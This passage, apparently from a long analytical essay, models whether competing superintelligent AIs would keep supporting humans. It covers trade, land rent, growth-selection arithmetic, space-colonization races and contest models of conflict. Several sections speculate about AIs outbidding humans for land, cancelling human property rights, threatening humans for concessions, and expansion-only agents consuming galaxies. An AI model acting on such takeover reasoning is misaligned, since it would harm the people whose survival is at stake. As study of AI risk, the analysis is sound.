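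An owner interested only in its own income would not subsidize unprofitable workers. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), adding a fixed resource to the economy limits how much capital an owner will accumulate if it weighs present against future consumption. Beyond that limit, the return on more capital is too low to cover depreciation and compensate the owner for waiting, so the owner consumes the income instead. An owner that valued expansion for its own sake could keep accumulating. Whether such owners would gradually displace those that consume their rent depends on how land changes hands, which the example leaves out.

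### Could humans live by trade?

Some people hope that humans could pay for their own upkeep by working, even if AIs were better at every job. They appeal to Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, which shows that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is more productive at everything.

Yudkowsky gives an example of gains from trade in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. In Freedonia, 10 hotdogs take 6 hours to make and 15 buns take 4 hours. In Sylvania, either batch takes 10 hours. If each country makes its own 30 hotdogs and 30 buns, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50. Both can work less if Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs, Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs, and Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs. Freedonia then works 25 hours and Sylvania 45, and each still has 30 hotdogs and 30 buns.

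Yudkowsky accepts the arithmetic but replies that it assumes the workers survive. It shows that Sylvania does better by trading than by not trading, but Sylvanians could still earn too little to eat. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was not always worth the price of their hay. In the worked example, a human who did a tenth of an AI's work would earn a tenth of its wage, or 1 unit a year. That is better than nothing, but a human who needs 10 units a year will still die without another source of income.

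His second objection is about land. A superintelligence deciding whether to leave humans their sunlight would compare what they could produce for it with what it could produce using the same sunlight. On the physical estimates given earlier, and ignoring conversion losses, the sunlight that grows one person's food could power more than three million minds running as software at the thermodynamic minimum. Even if real machines used a thousand times the minimum energy, a person would have to out-produce more than 3,000 of them to be worth the sunlight.

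Comparative advantage has a stronger form, in which human and machine work differ enough that more of one makes the other more valuable. Trammell and Korinek work out when this would raise wages despite a fixed supply of land, assuming that all technological progress makes machines more productive. Wages rise if the elasticity of substitution between humans and machines is less than 1 divided by land's share of income. This elasticity measures how readily employers switch between the two when their relative price changes. With a 30% land share the limit is about 3.3, and with a 5% share it is 20, which describes very close substitutes. So wages could still rise if AIs were good but imperfect replacements for humans.

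But technologically mature AIs would probably be almost perfect replacements in most jobs, except those in which the customer wants a human. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, sport, the arts, religious services and human oversight of AI values, and note that spending on horses never fell to zero after the car arrived. They don't think economic theory can predict what such services would be worth. Even if a market for human performers survived, it could support very few people, since most are not good enough at sport, for example, to make a living from it.

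The customers would need money too. Any wages they earned would be subject to the same competition, which means many of them would have to be property owners, human or AI. The AIs would not need humans as customers. In Darden's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Korinek describes an economy of machines producing for other machines as a real possibility.

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* reaches a similar conclusion about the long run. New technology might support wages for a while by making human labour more productive. But the article calls it highly plausible that wages will fall below what humans need to survive once progress slows and land and energy become the main constraints. A mature civilization has by definition almost nothing left to invent, so in that case this argument seems stronger than the hope that humans could live by trade.

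### Living from property

A human who earns no wage can still receive rent. Hanson told Gizmodo that most humans would need assets besides their ability to work, "like stocks, bonds, real estate, or patents". Some of these would keep their value better than others at technological maturity. Patents expire, and there would be few new inventions to patent. A share in a company would be worth much more if the company owned energy or land than if it owned only AIs.

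A critic of Hanson, writing for Econlib (2016), thinks humans could do very well this way. If foragers and subsistence farmers owned 90% of the industrial world's financial assets and housing, nobody would call them marginalized, even if few of them ran companies. The humans in Hanson's scenario would be outnumbered but "fabulously wealthy". This assumes humans still own most of the economy, but they could live on far less. Someone who owned 1% of the land in the worked example would receive 28 units a year, nearly three times the 10 a human needs.

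Korinek and Stiglitz describe how humans might nevertheless become worse off. At first, AIs mainly want things people have little use for, such as silicon, and humans benefit from cheap goods. As the AIs multiply, they bid up the price of land and energy until people with limited incomes can't afford enough of either. The human population could shrink without anyone starving, because people may decide they can't afford children. Humans who own the land and energy they use would be safe from these price rises.

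The danger is that human owners will sell their property to AIs. Korinek and Stiglitz think humans may be less patient than AIs, and that AIs may offer high prices because they can earn more from the same resources. Selling at a fair price does not make the owners poorer at first, but they may then spend the proceeds too quickly. For example, at 5% interest, land that brings in 100 a year is worth 2,000. A family that sells it and spends 150 a year will run out of money in about 22 years, whereas a family that keeps the land and spends only the rent can go on indefinitely, provided the rent holds up. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore suggest limiting humans' ability to sell such property to AIs. For energy, which people use up, they propose permanent rights to a regular supply, or an income that rises with the price of energy.

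Most people alive today own little land or energy, so protecting existing property would still leave many of them with nothing to live on. A government could support humans by taxing land rent. This wouldn't lower output, because the tax doesn't reduce the amount of land, whereas taxing work or investment discourages it. Hanson also preferred taxing uploads to restricting them, because he expected total wealth to rise. If every owner paid the same rate, none would fall behind the others by paying, which removes much of the pressure against generosity. But somebody would have to be strong enough to collect the tax from the AIs. Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge that their proposals assume superintelligent AIs will not use their power to cancel human property rights.

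## Growth and selection models: whether agents that spend on others are displaced

On the competition view, rivals eventually displace an AI that supports humans because it has less to reinvest. A simple growth model shows how much the AI would have to spend on humans for that to happen.

### The cost of giving during growth

Suppose two AIs start with the same resources and earn the same return on them. The selfish one reinvests all its income. The generous one gives away a fraction e of its income and reinvests the rest, so its growth rate is lower by that fraction. When the selfish AI has grown by a factor of G, the generous one has grown by only G^(1−e). Its holdings, as a fraction of its rival's, are

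G^(1−e) / G = exp(−e × ln G)

The natural logarithm, ln G, rises very slowly, from about 23 when G is ten billion to about 92 when G is 10⁴⁰.

A factor of 10⁴⁰ is a generous allowance for the growth still to come. Humanity uses about 18 terawatts. Capturing the light of every star in 4 billion galaxies would multiply that by about 2 × 10³⁴, if each galaxy had as many stars as the Milky Way and each star were as bright as the Sun. The rest of the 10⁴⁰ allows for technology that gets half a million times as much out of each joule. The table also shows a factor of 10²⁰⁰, the growth that Hanson considered impossible.

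| Share of income given away | Holdings relative to rival's, G = 10⁴⁰ | Holdings relative to rival's, G = 10²⁰⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| 1% | 40% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 63% |
| One millionth | 99.99% | 99.95% |
| One billionth | about 1 part in 10 million less | about 5 parts in 10 million less |

An AI that gives away a billionth of its income ends up with almost as much as a selfish rival, but one that gives away a tenth ends up with a negligible amount by comparison. The loss becomes large somewhere around 1%. At 0.75%, the generous AI ends up with half as much as the selfish one.

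The formula assumes that the AI always gives away the same fraction of its income, but supporting a fixed number of humans takes a shrinking fraction of a growing income. The income left after this spending grows at the full rate, so the generous AI ends up with 1 − e₀ times its rival's holdings, where e₀ is the fraction of its income spent on humans at the start. If that fraction is 10%, the AI ends up with 10% less than its rival instead of 10,000 times less.

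How far an AI falls behind its rival therefore depends on when it starts sparing Earth. An AI that started when doing so took 99% of its income would finish with a hundredth of its rival's holdings. If it started when its economy already used 1% of the Sun's output, it would finish with about one part in 22 million less than its rival.

The AI that gives away a tenth of its income falls behind without becoming poor, since it has still grown by a factor of 10³⁶. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, distinguishes two ways of losing to a competitor: running out of resources and dying out, or surviving with a shrinking share of the total. He regards even a shrinking share as a disaster, because the winners use up resources that could have supported worthwhile lives. For humans who need only a tiny amount, a shrinking share is dangerous mainly if the winners can later seize what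 the generous AI still has.

Sparing humans could also benefit an AI by showing potential partners that it keeps its promises. In that case, e should be the resources spent on humans minus those gained through the reputation. Bostrom considers a more general idea, that art and play survive because they advertise the fitness of those with resources to spare for them. He is sceptical, since auditors could inspect an advanced mind directly, using far fewer resources. An AI that passed such an inspection would not need to keep humans to prove its reliability.

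### Savers and investors

The same arithmetic applies to people who live off investments. Suppose two families earn 5% a year, and one reinvests everything while the other spends a tenth of its return. Both grow richer, but the second family's wealth relative to the first halves about every 140 years, and after about 1,800 years it has a ten-thousandth as much.

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) applies selection to space colonists. It cites as a precedent the work of the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley on how markets select among investors. This kind of selection favours whoever has the highest long-run growth rate, who need not be the one who spends least or takes the largest risks. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a bet on heads either doubles the stake or loses it, a gambler who stakes a fifth of her money each time will typically grow 2% richer per toss.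 One who stakes half will typically lose 3% per toss, even though his average winnings are higher, because a few very lucky runs pull up the average.

Skill could therefore matter far more than generosity. An AI that earned a return of 5.0001% instead of 5% would gain 20,000 times what it lost by giving away a billionth of its income. Such an advantage would be hard to keep at technological maturity, when everyone has roughly the same methods. While growth lasts, though, small differences in judgement and luck would probably determine which AIs were richest long before gifts of that size could.

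### After growth ends

Once total resources stop growing, a generous AI no longer falls behind by reinvesting less. Each owner's share of the total can then change only if resources change hands. An AI that owns a star and spends all the rent on humans still owns the star the next year, and rivals that saved their rent cannot buy it unless the owner agrees to sell. If nobody sells, mortgages or loses what they own, selection stops, however the owners use their income.

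If holdings do change hands, a handicap too small to matter during growth can eventually become decisive. Suppose that generous owners lose a billionth of their relative share in every generation, meaning each round in which resources can pass from one holder to another. After n generations, their holdings relative to their rivals' would be exp(−n / 10⁹) of what they were at the start. That is about a half after 700 million generations and roughly 1 in 22,000 after 10 billion. If a generation lasts a year, 10 billion generations is less than the current age of the universe, and the smallest stars will burn for hundreds of times longer than that.

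Population geneticists have a rule of thumb that luck outweighs a handicap this small, one part in a billion, unless there are roughly a billion or more competitors. In a civilization with a thousand independent owners, one type of owner would probably take over by luck, and generous owners would have almost as good a chance as selfish ones. In a civilization with trillions of owners, selection against the generous ones would outweigh luck.

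Selection can also displace generous owners only if some owners are selfish, and none would be if every owner were generous and every successor inherited its values exactly. Bostrom thinks advanced beings could reduce copying errors to almost nothing, for example by checking each copy against the original before running it. He is more worried about changes that such checks would not catch, such as those that come from learning, adding new abilities, or combining parts of different minds. Preventing all of these might require a society that allows no experiments.

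How much this matters depends on which way values drift and how often. Suppose that in each generation one in a million generous successors turns selfish, and one in a million selfish successors turns generous. Drift is then a thousand times faster than selection with a selfish advantage of one billionth per generation, so the population stays close to half generous for as long as the process lasts. If only one in a trillion switches each way, selection dominates and about one owner in a thousand is generous.

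It is optimistic, however, to assume equal drift in both directions, because concern for humans is a fairly specific value and a random change is more likely to destroy it than to create it. If generous owners became selfish a thousand times as often as selfish owners became generous, only about one owner in a thousand would eventually be generous, even without selection.

### The race for empty space

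Secure property rights protect only what someone already owns, and at first no one will own the other galaxies. Hanson modeled how colonists would compete for them. In his model, a colony grows at an "oasis", such as a star, and then launches "seeds" to other oases. He assumes that an empty oasis goes to whoever arrives first, that colonists differ in what they want, and that the process goes on long enough for selection to determine how colonists at the frontier behave.

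Suppose a colony launches 1,000 seeds and ten of them found new colonies. Its descendants are then multiplying more than they need to. A colony that launched sooner, or sent faster seeds and lost more of them on the way, could still replace itself and would pull ahead. This continues until only one seed from each oasis survives on average. Colonists at the front choose the strategy that maximizes

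x / T, subject to N / A ≥ 1

where x is the distance a seed travels, T is the time between one landing and the next, N is the number of seeds launched, and A is the number needed for one to survive. Anything a colony spends on comfort reduces N, so colonists who spend on comfort fall back from the front.

Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns through the "cosmic commons". In his model, colonists use up the resources that support rapid growth and largely leave those that support only slower growth, perhaps including most starlight. He proposes this as a reason we might see a quiet sky even if colonists had once passed nearby. He also mentions that later, slower waves of colonists with different preferences might use what was left, but he does not model them in detail.

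Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, applies the idea to our descendants a million years from now. Those at the front devote few resources to luxuries, and those who fall slightly behind gamble on risky ways to catch up. He gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions fit at least 5% of our descendants, so he takes the scenario seriously without treating it as everyone's likely fate.

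Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that a civilization that cares about welfare could expand almost as fast as *expansion-only agents*, which value growth and consumption of resources for their own sake, by settling space first and creating good lives afterwards. A probe needs an enormous store of data for navigation and manufacturing, and an instruction to start creating good lives later might increase that store by a billionth. Because data make up only a small part of a probe, Shulman suggests that the instruction might slow it by a trillionth. Over 10 billion light years, that would delay it by about four days.

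In an unlimited universe, even a tiny difference in speed would eventually let faster probes get around slower ones and enclose them. But the reachable universe is finite, so expansion ends before the faster probes can get far enough ahead to do this.

How much the slower civilization loses depends on the size of its handicap. If two civilizations start 10 light years apart, the slower one is first to reach everything within a ball whose radius is about 5 light years divided by the handicap. A handicap of a trillionth gives a radius of 5 trillion light years, hundreds of times further than any probe can travel, so the two would split the reachable galaxies almost equally. A handicap of 1% gives a radius of about 500 light years, and the faster civilization would take nearly everything else.

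Two AIs that start in the same solar system have no such distance between them, so in principle the one that is four days slower would lose every distant galaxy. Shulman expects chance factors, such as collisions with debris and the uneven spacing of stars, to outweigh a difference this small. That seems reasonable for four days, but they would not make up the gap for an AI that fell a million years behind because it lived comfortably along the way.

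Shulman also argues that a patient civilization would waste less towards the end of the race for territory. Early on, burning a solar system for a little extra speed can win more territory than it uses up, so even a patient civilization would burn some. Once few galaxies remain within reach, extra speed gains almost nothing, so the civilization can keep the last systems it settles for better uses.

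Hanson largely accepted this in a comment, agreeing that patient colonists could save a large share of the resources if they controlled much of the original frontier and competed as aggressively as everyone else. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control, because they couldn't use an oasis for anything else until it was too far behind the frontier to affect the race. Shulman replied that programming a probe to be patient is a different problem from finding a patient person.

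Another reader objected that some probes might lose the instruction and spread faster without it, and that settlers whose systems took a lot of resources to defend would have to devote everything to weapons. Shulman had already argued that harmful mutations are far rarer in computers than in living things, because computers can compare spare copies of their data and correct errors. He responded to the point about defence by citing the distances between stars, but whether distance reduces the resources needed for defence is a question for models of conflict.

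### Short hops and long jumps

Hanson's result depends on many generations of colonization. In his 2008 scenario, no seed can reliably cross a million light years in a single voyage, so colonists have to stop often. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, contrasts this with the plan he and Armstrong proposed, in which one solar system sends probes directly to every reachable galaxy and each probe then settles the stars around it. If generous colonists establish 10% fewer colonies than their rivals in each generation, they have 19% fewer after two generations, but after 100 generations their rivals have about 38,000 times as many.

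The share formula assumes that a slightly poorer AI gets a slightly smaller share. This assumption fails for long jumps, because a race for a galaxy has one winner. Sandberg points out that if two groups can see each other's plans, the richer one can send a probe of the same mass to each of its rival's targets and use its extra resources to make the probes faster, so it would reach every target first.

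His energy formula implies a close race. A group that turns a fraction f of its mass into probes, and converts the rest into launch energy with perfect efficiency, can launch them at c√(1 − f²), where c is the speed of light. If f is 0.27, the probes travel at about 96% of light speed. If another group had a billionth less mass and sent the same number of equally heavy probes, they would arrive about ten months later after travelling 10 billion light years, ignoring the expansion of the universe.

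Sandberg does not expect the richer group to take everything in practice. Dust and radiation limit how fast a probe can safely travel, and once both groups have reached that speed, extra energy does not help the richer group. The poorer group can also concentrate on a few targets or launch early in secret. In those cases, luck and surprise would matter more than a billionth of either group's mass.

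Christiano guessed that an AI would accept a month's delay in order to keep Earth livable. According to the formula, the AI could make up that month with about a billionth more mass for a galaxy a billion light years away, but would need about 40% more for the nearest star. An AI that spared humans would therefore risk losing nearby stars to a rival with equal resources, but a very small advantage in resources would let it compete for distant galaxies.

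### Copying a rival's strategy

Shulman's patient civilization does what its rivals do until the race is over. In 2019, Christiano introduced a name for this idea, "strategy-stealing", to discussions of AI, borrowing it from the mathematics of games. There, the argument shows, for example, that the second player in noughts and crosses cannot have a strategy that always wins. If such a strategy existed, the first player could make any opening move and then use it, because an extra mark never hurts the player who made it.

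The *strategy-stealing assumption* is the claim that an agent, whatever its values, can copy its rivals' best strategy and so keep its share of influence. For example, an AI that wants happy humans and an AI that wants paperclips can mine the same asteroids and build the same probes. They need to behave differently only at the end, when one makes homes and the other makes paperclips.

In a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith listed several ways this could fail. The most relevant to humans is that an agent may have something fragile to protect. An AI that wants paperclips can wait until the competition is over to make them, but an AI that cares about the people alive now has to keep them alive throughout. A rival could also threaten those people to extract concessions from the AI.

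Other items on his list concern what an agent is willing to do. An AI that refuses to lie or steal may lose to one that does both. If the most effective strategy involves suffering or tyranny, a good agent that copies it may keep its share of resources but cause some of the harm it wanted to prevent. Hasty agents may get ahead of agents that stop to think, even if the hasty ones would later regret their choices. Some values may also spread more easily through persuasion.

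Expansion-only agents are the example Carlsmith finds most worrying. If burning an entire galaxy would get the next wave of probes to their destination 1% faster, an expansion-only agent would burn it, because it has no other use for the galaxy. An AI that wants paperclips would hesitate, because it could make paperclips from the galaxy instead. A civilization that fully copied the expansion-only agent would have nothing left at the end, so at some point it would have to stop copying and accept a slower speed.

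Carlsmith and Shulman disagree on this point, partly about the physics. Shulman thinks the extra speed from burning more resources becomes trivial as the reachable universe fills up. Carlsmith says he isn't an expert on space colonization and treats the size of the advantage as unknown. If the best probes soon reach a speed limit set by dust, as Sandberg thinks possible, burning more resources may make them very little faster.

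Carlsmith also concedes that his test is rather strict, because the rival can have any possible value system and it would be surprising if none of them had an advantage over good values. Expansion-only agents are a danger only if somebody creates them or competition gradually produces them. Competition could plausibly do so, since an agent that comes to value power for its own sake may acquire more of it than one that treats power as a means. But a rival with ordinary ambitions also wants something to remain at the end, which makes it much easier to bargain with.

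### What agreement can fix

Carlsmith separates two problems that he thinks Alexander's essay on Moloch treats as one. In the first, competition leaves everyone worse off than they could be. Two countries that each build 1,000 missiles may be no safer than if each had built ten, and both would prefer to spend the money on something else. The same is true of two AIs that race to burn galaxies if both would rather use the galaxies for something else. An agreement that each side can trust would solve the problem, and nobody has a reason to oppose it.

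Bostrom suggests that advanced AIs might be able to inspect one another's minds and permanently commit themselves to an alliance, which human governments cannot do. During a war, agents who care about more than expansion could negotiate a place in a winning coalition in return for a guarantee of their safety afterwards. He thinks reaching peace this way would involve heavy losses and risk.

In the second problem, one side's values give it an advantage that it does not want to give up. An expansion-only agent does not regard a burned galaxy as a waste, so it gains nothing from a promise to stop burning galaxies. It might accept territory in exchange for peace, but its rivals would then be giving it more to burn. Carlsmith thinks the only solution is to stop such agents from arising, or from growing strong enough to matter. He is uneasy about this because an authority with that much control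 could be tyrannical or incompetent, or could end exploration and change.

In 2004, Bostrom proposed taxing the most ruthlessly efficient ways of living and subsidizing worthwhile ones, so that generosity would no longer be a handicap. A single country or planet could not do this for long, because rivals without the tax would outgrow it, and it might abandon the policy early if it foresaw this. Bostrom therefore argues that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, could control selection permanently.

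Bostrom's argument is strongest when the policy takes a large share of a power's income. A power that spent a tenth of its income on good lives would face the problem he describes, but one that spent a billionth on keeping humans alive could do so for a very long time before falling noticeably behind. Bostrom's larger aim of filling the universe with worthwhile lives may require a singleton even if the survival of a few billion humans does not.

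The low price also weakens Bostrom's concern that a million agents might all want worthwhile lives to continue, yet each might leave the others to pay. This is a serious obstacle when no single agent can make much difference. But if one AI could support all of humanity with a billionth of its income, it would not have to wait for the others, as long as it cared enough to spend that much.

### Does competition go on changing values?

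Strategy-stealing implies that every capable agent eventually competes in the same way, passes its goals on intact, and spends its winnings as it likes. Competition would then affect how much each agent owned but would no longer change agents' goals.

The main objection is that passing goals on intact takes effort. An AI that designs a more capable successor has to check that the successor has the same goals. If it cannot be sure, it may have to delay the new design or make fewer copies. An AI that accepts successors with any goals can skip these checks. If the checks slowed growth by 0.1%, the careful AI would finish with 91% of its rival's resources. If they slowed it by 10%, it would finish with a ten-thousandth.

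Any AI that cares what its successors value has to check them, whether it wants to help humans or make paperclips. These checks could handicap it far more than supporting humans would. Giving humans a billionth of its income would barely slow an AI down, but it might still lose to a rival that saves 10% by not caring what its successors value.

Present AI systems have no separate component for goals that designers could leave alone while upgrading the rest. Designers could build one, but a new way of understanding the world might still change what an old goal refers to. Bostrom suggests another safeguard, in which a mind appoints an earlier copy of itself to supervise its changes and reverse any the copy would not have approved of. The copy would use some resources, but probably much less than a tenth of a growing economy.

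Carelessness should also become less of an advantage at technological maturity. Nobody gains by rushing out a new design when there are almost no better designs to find, and an AI can keep using one it has already checked. Competition could still change values as AIs learn or reorganize themselves, but without a rush to adopt new designs, it would probably have lost its strongest means of doing so. What careless agents had already gained during growth would matter more than any advantage they had afterwards.

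An authority that wanted to prevent careless or expansion-only agents from spreading would therefore have to act early. Hanson explains that a growing home civilization can overtake colonists who break its rules, because it can send richer and more advanced expeditions after them. Once its growth and innovation slow, it can no longer catch colonists with a long enough lead. Bostrom proposes that a singleton postpone wide-ranging colonization until it can build probes that reliably obey its basic laws. Waiting 1,000 years would put only about one part in four million of the reachable universe out of range, so a singleton would lose little by waiting. An AI with a rival could not safely wait, because the rival might launch in the meantime.

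## Conflict models: how much of the surplus rivals spend on fighting each other

In the worked economic example, the landowner received 2,810 a year in rent after the workers had covered their upkeep. The example assumed that nobody could take the land by force. If ten AIs claimed the land and no court could settle the dispute, each would spend some of the rent on weapons, because an unarmed claimant would lose everything. The money spent on weapons could not be used to support humans.

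### The standard contest

Economists usually analyse such disputes with a formula that Gordon Tullock used in 1980. There are n rivals for a prize worth V, and each chooses how much to spend on fighting. If rival i spends xᵢ, its share of the prize is

xᵢ^r / (x₁^r + x₂^r + … + xₙ^r)

The exponent r, called *decisiveness*, measures how strongly extra spending raises a rival's share. If one of two rivals spends twice as much as the other, it gets 52% of the prize when r is 0.1, 67% when r is 1 and 80% when r is 2. The formula can also describe each rival's chance of winning the whole prize instead of its share, which makes no difference to a rival that cares only about its average winnings.

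Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, work out what two rivals spend, and their method extends to any number. Each rival wants its winnings minus its spending to be as large as possible, so it keeps spending until one more unit wins back exactly one unit of the prize. When all n rivals spend the same amount x, one more unit raises a rival's share by r(n − 1) / (n²x). Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

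r(n − 1)V / (n²x) = 1, so x = r(n − 1)V / n²

and the n rivals together spend

nx = r × (n − 1)/n × V

| Number of rivals | Share of prize spent, r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 25% | 50% |
| 10 | 9% | 45% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 50% | 99.9% |

Ten AIs fighting over the rent of 2,810 would therefore spend 2,529 of it in total if r were 1, but only 253 if r were 0.1.

The formula assumes that the rivals are identical, choose at the same time and cannot make binding agreements. It also requires r to be no more than n/(n − 1), which is 2 for two rivals and about 1.1 for ten. Above that limit, the formula implies that the rivals together spend more than the prize is worth, so each would do better by staying out, and no fixed level of spending is stable. In the extreme case where the bigger spender always wins, two rivals each pick an amount at random between zero and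 V, and their combined spending averages V.

Nobody knows what r would be for a war between AIs. In 2006, Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of r even for human conflicts.

The low figures in the table also depend on the formula's odd assumption that the first tiny amount of spending is extremely effective. When r is 0.1, a rival that spends a ten-billionth as much as its only competitor still gets 9% of the prize. *Asymmetric Contests with General Technologies* (Cornes and Hartley, 2001) shows that if the first unit of spending has only a limited effect, and each extra unit helps less than the one before, total spending approaches the full value of the prize as the number of rivals grows. A thousand AIs might therefore spend far more than 10% of the prize on fighting, even if large arsenals were hardly better than medium-sized ones.

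Spending can also be higher when rivals have to produce the prize themselves. In another model that Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe, each side divides its resources between weapons and production, and the two sides then fight over everything they have produced. Each puts a fraction r/(1 + r) into weapons. With n rivals, the fraction becomes

r(n − 1) / (1 + r(n − 1))

This matches the earlier result when r is 1. But when r is 0.1, ten rivals put 47% of their resources into weapons instead of 9%, and a thousand rivals put in 99%. With ten rivals, each expects to keep only a tenth of what it makes, so it gives up little by making weapons instead. A star gives off energy whether or not anybody works, so the fixed prize is probably a better model of a struggle over energy. The second model fits a struggle over factories and their products.

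### What fighting would leave for humans

A thousand rivals with r equal to 1 would spend 99.9% of the prize's value fighting over it. If the prize were the Sun's whole output, the remaining 0.1% would still be about two million times the sunlight that reaches Earth.

But the thousand rivals would have to divide that remainder among themselves. When r is 1, each is left with V/n², which here is a millionth of the Sun's output, or about 2,200 times Earth's share. With more than about 47,000 rivals, no single rival could light Earth with what it had left, although together they would still have thousands of times as much energy as Earth needs. The limit is higher for ways of supporting humans that take less energy, at about 120,000 rivals for artificial habitats and 22 million for the energy in food alone.

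In this model, a rival stops building weapons when more of them would use up more resources than they would win. It can therefore spend what it has left on humans without losing any territory.

In the model where rivals produce the prize themselves, part of the loss from an AI's generosity falls on its rival. Suppose two equally productive AIs compete with r equal to 1, and one gives 100 units to humans before either side arms. With less to fight over, each side spends 25 fewer units on weapons and has 25 fewer to consume, so the giver loses only a quarter of what it gives away. The poorer side catches up by putting a larger fraction of its resources into weapons, which the economist Jack Hirshleifer called the paradox of power. The result holds only if the rival cannot seize what the humans receive and neither side has less than a third of the other's resources.

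Humans who own property themselves are in a worse position, because in all these models an owner who spends nothing on weapons loses everything to any rival that spends something. The earlier proposal that humans live on rent therefore depends on someone armed protecting their title to the land.

A contest is more dangerous when the loser is destroyed. Suppose two AIs fight one war for the Sun's whole output, and one has half a billionth fewer weapons because it spared Earth. Its chance of winning falls below 50% by about a quarter of that shortfall multiplied by r, which measures how strongly the outcome depends on relative force. If r is 1, sparing Earth lowers its chance by about one in nine billion. For its chance to fall to 40%, r would have to be about 900 million, which leaves almost no room for luck. If the economy used only a millionth of the Sun's output, sparing Earth would take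 a much larger share, and an r of about 900 would be enough to lower the chance to 40%. Any shortfall could therefore mean elimination, but only in a war that the larger force is almost certain to win.

Selection can also make rivals more aggressive without a final war. An agent that only wants resources compares what it spends with what it wins, but an agent that survives by staying ahead of others also gains when a rival loses. This added incentive raises total spending from r × (n − 1)/n × V to r × V, so two rivals with r equal to 1 spend the entire prize instead of half. *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests with Stochastic Participation* (Gu, Hehenkamp and Leininger, 2018) finds that such rivals can spend more than the prize is worth if r is above 1, meaning that extra spending becomes more effective as it grows.

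Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Evolutionary determinants of war*, find that selection also makes rivals reject some peaceful divisions they would accept if they cared only about their own holdings. They consider small groups, such as neighbouring countries. With a thousand rivals, each has little reason to harm another, because doing so also helps all the rest, and selection raises total spending only from 99.9% to 100% of the prize.

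Under this kind of selection, a rival grows by using its leftover income, so gifts to humans now slow its growth. The slowdown is the same as in the earlier growth model, and it is very small for a gift of a billionth.

### When one rival wins everything

The calculations so far assume that the same rivals keep competing. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) studied when that assumption holds. He defined anarchy as a system in which participants can seize and defend resources without regulation from above, and argued that it can be quite orderly. His examples include gangs in Prohibition-era Chicago and male elephant seals fighting over females. Anarchy lasts only if decisiveness is low enough and every participant has enough income to survive. Otherwise it gives way to a hierarchy or "amorphy", in which nobody holds territory and everyone consumes resources on the move, like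 fish in the open sea.

Decisiveness (r) matters because a side that wins territory can use it to build more weapons and win more. Suppose two sides each have weapons in proportion to their territory, and the contest formula redivides the territory every round. One side starts with 10% more than the other. If r is 0.5, its lead shrinks to 5% after one round and 2% after two. If r is 2, its lead grows to 21%, then 46%, and after six rounds it has more than 400 times as much territory as the other.

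The tipping point in this simple version is r = 1. In *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, Hausken (2006) places the breakdown in Hirshleifer's model at some value above 1. Hausken also finds that the breakdown disappears if the rivals are groups whose members have trouble acting together, so fighting and production can remain stable even at high decisiveness. An AI made up of many copies with the same goal would have less of this trouble than a human army, so Hirshleifer's version is probably the better guide.

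This limits how long rivals could go on wasting nearly everything. If decisiveness is well above 1, one side soon wins and has no one left to arm against. If it is well below 1, the rivals may coexist for a long time, but in a contest for a fixed prize they usually spend much less on fighting. Spending 99% of a fixed prize on fighting year after year requires decisiveness close to 1 and a large number of rivals, each able to survive on a ten-thousandth of the prize or less.

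The number of rivals may also fall without a decisive war. Papazyan (2026) models competing lineages that build up power, which helps them win later conflicts over resources. In large societies where nothing checks this competition, power generally ends up with a few lineages. Three equal remaining rivals would spend two thirds of the prize on fighting if r were 1, compared with 99.9% for a thousand rivals.

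### Attack and defence between stars

Rivals also spend less when territory is hard to take. Garfinkel and Skaperdas add a defender's advantage to the contest formula by giving the defender a probability φ of winning when both sides have equal weapons. For two rivals, total spending becomes

2 × r × φ × (1 − φ) × V

If r is 1 and φ is 50%, the rivals spend half the prize's value fighting over it, as before. If φ is 99%, they spend only 2%, and the defender almost always keeps what it holds. This is *defence dominance*, meaning that holding resources takes much less effort than seizing them.

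In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, the philosopher William MacAskill suggests that star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack. If so, whoever held each system at the start could in principle keep it indefinitely. Owners might still sell or give away some systems, but the final distribution would depend heavily on the initial one. MacAskill is summarizing a longer Forethought paper, *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025).

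Distance is the main reason to expect defence dominance. An attacker has to carry or launch everything across several light years, while the defender can draw on the whole output of its own star. The defender may also have plenty of warning. If an attack fleet leaves a star 10 light years away at half the speed of light, the light from its launch arrives 10 years before the fleet.

Carlsmith is less sure that space warfare favours the defender, though people often tell him they are confident it does. He asks what would follow if it did not. Anyone living near expansion-only agents would then need a large arsenal, since such agents would not agree to limit weapons. One reader of his talk put the chance of defence dominance at about 80%, but added that the most efficient large structures in space may be easy targets because they change course too slowly to dodge.

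Speed makes this problem worse. A one-kilogram projectile travelling at half the speed of light carries about as much energy as a three-megaton bomb, and at 99% of light speed it carries about 130 megatons. If launched from 10 light years away, the faster projectile would arrive only about five weeks after the light from its launch. But the attacker has to supply all the energy, and dust could destroy the projectile on the way.

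Those projectiles would be better at destroying things than at capturing them. An attacker that wants a star's energy gains little by smashing the collectors, so the owner may keep its territory even if it cannot protect everything there. Humans are less secure than the territory. Earth cannot dodge either, so a rival could easily threaten them to extract concessions. Small, scattered habitats that changed course at random would be much harder to hit than a planet.

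### Rivals in one solar system

Before anyone owns distant stars, AIs may have to divide up the Sun. They would be close together. Light takes only about eight minutes to get from the Sun to Earth, and a projectile at 1% of light speed would take 14 hours. Solar collectors are thin, and those belonging to different owners might have crossing orbits. All this makes a surprise attack easier than it would be between stars, and a successful one more likely to settle the war.

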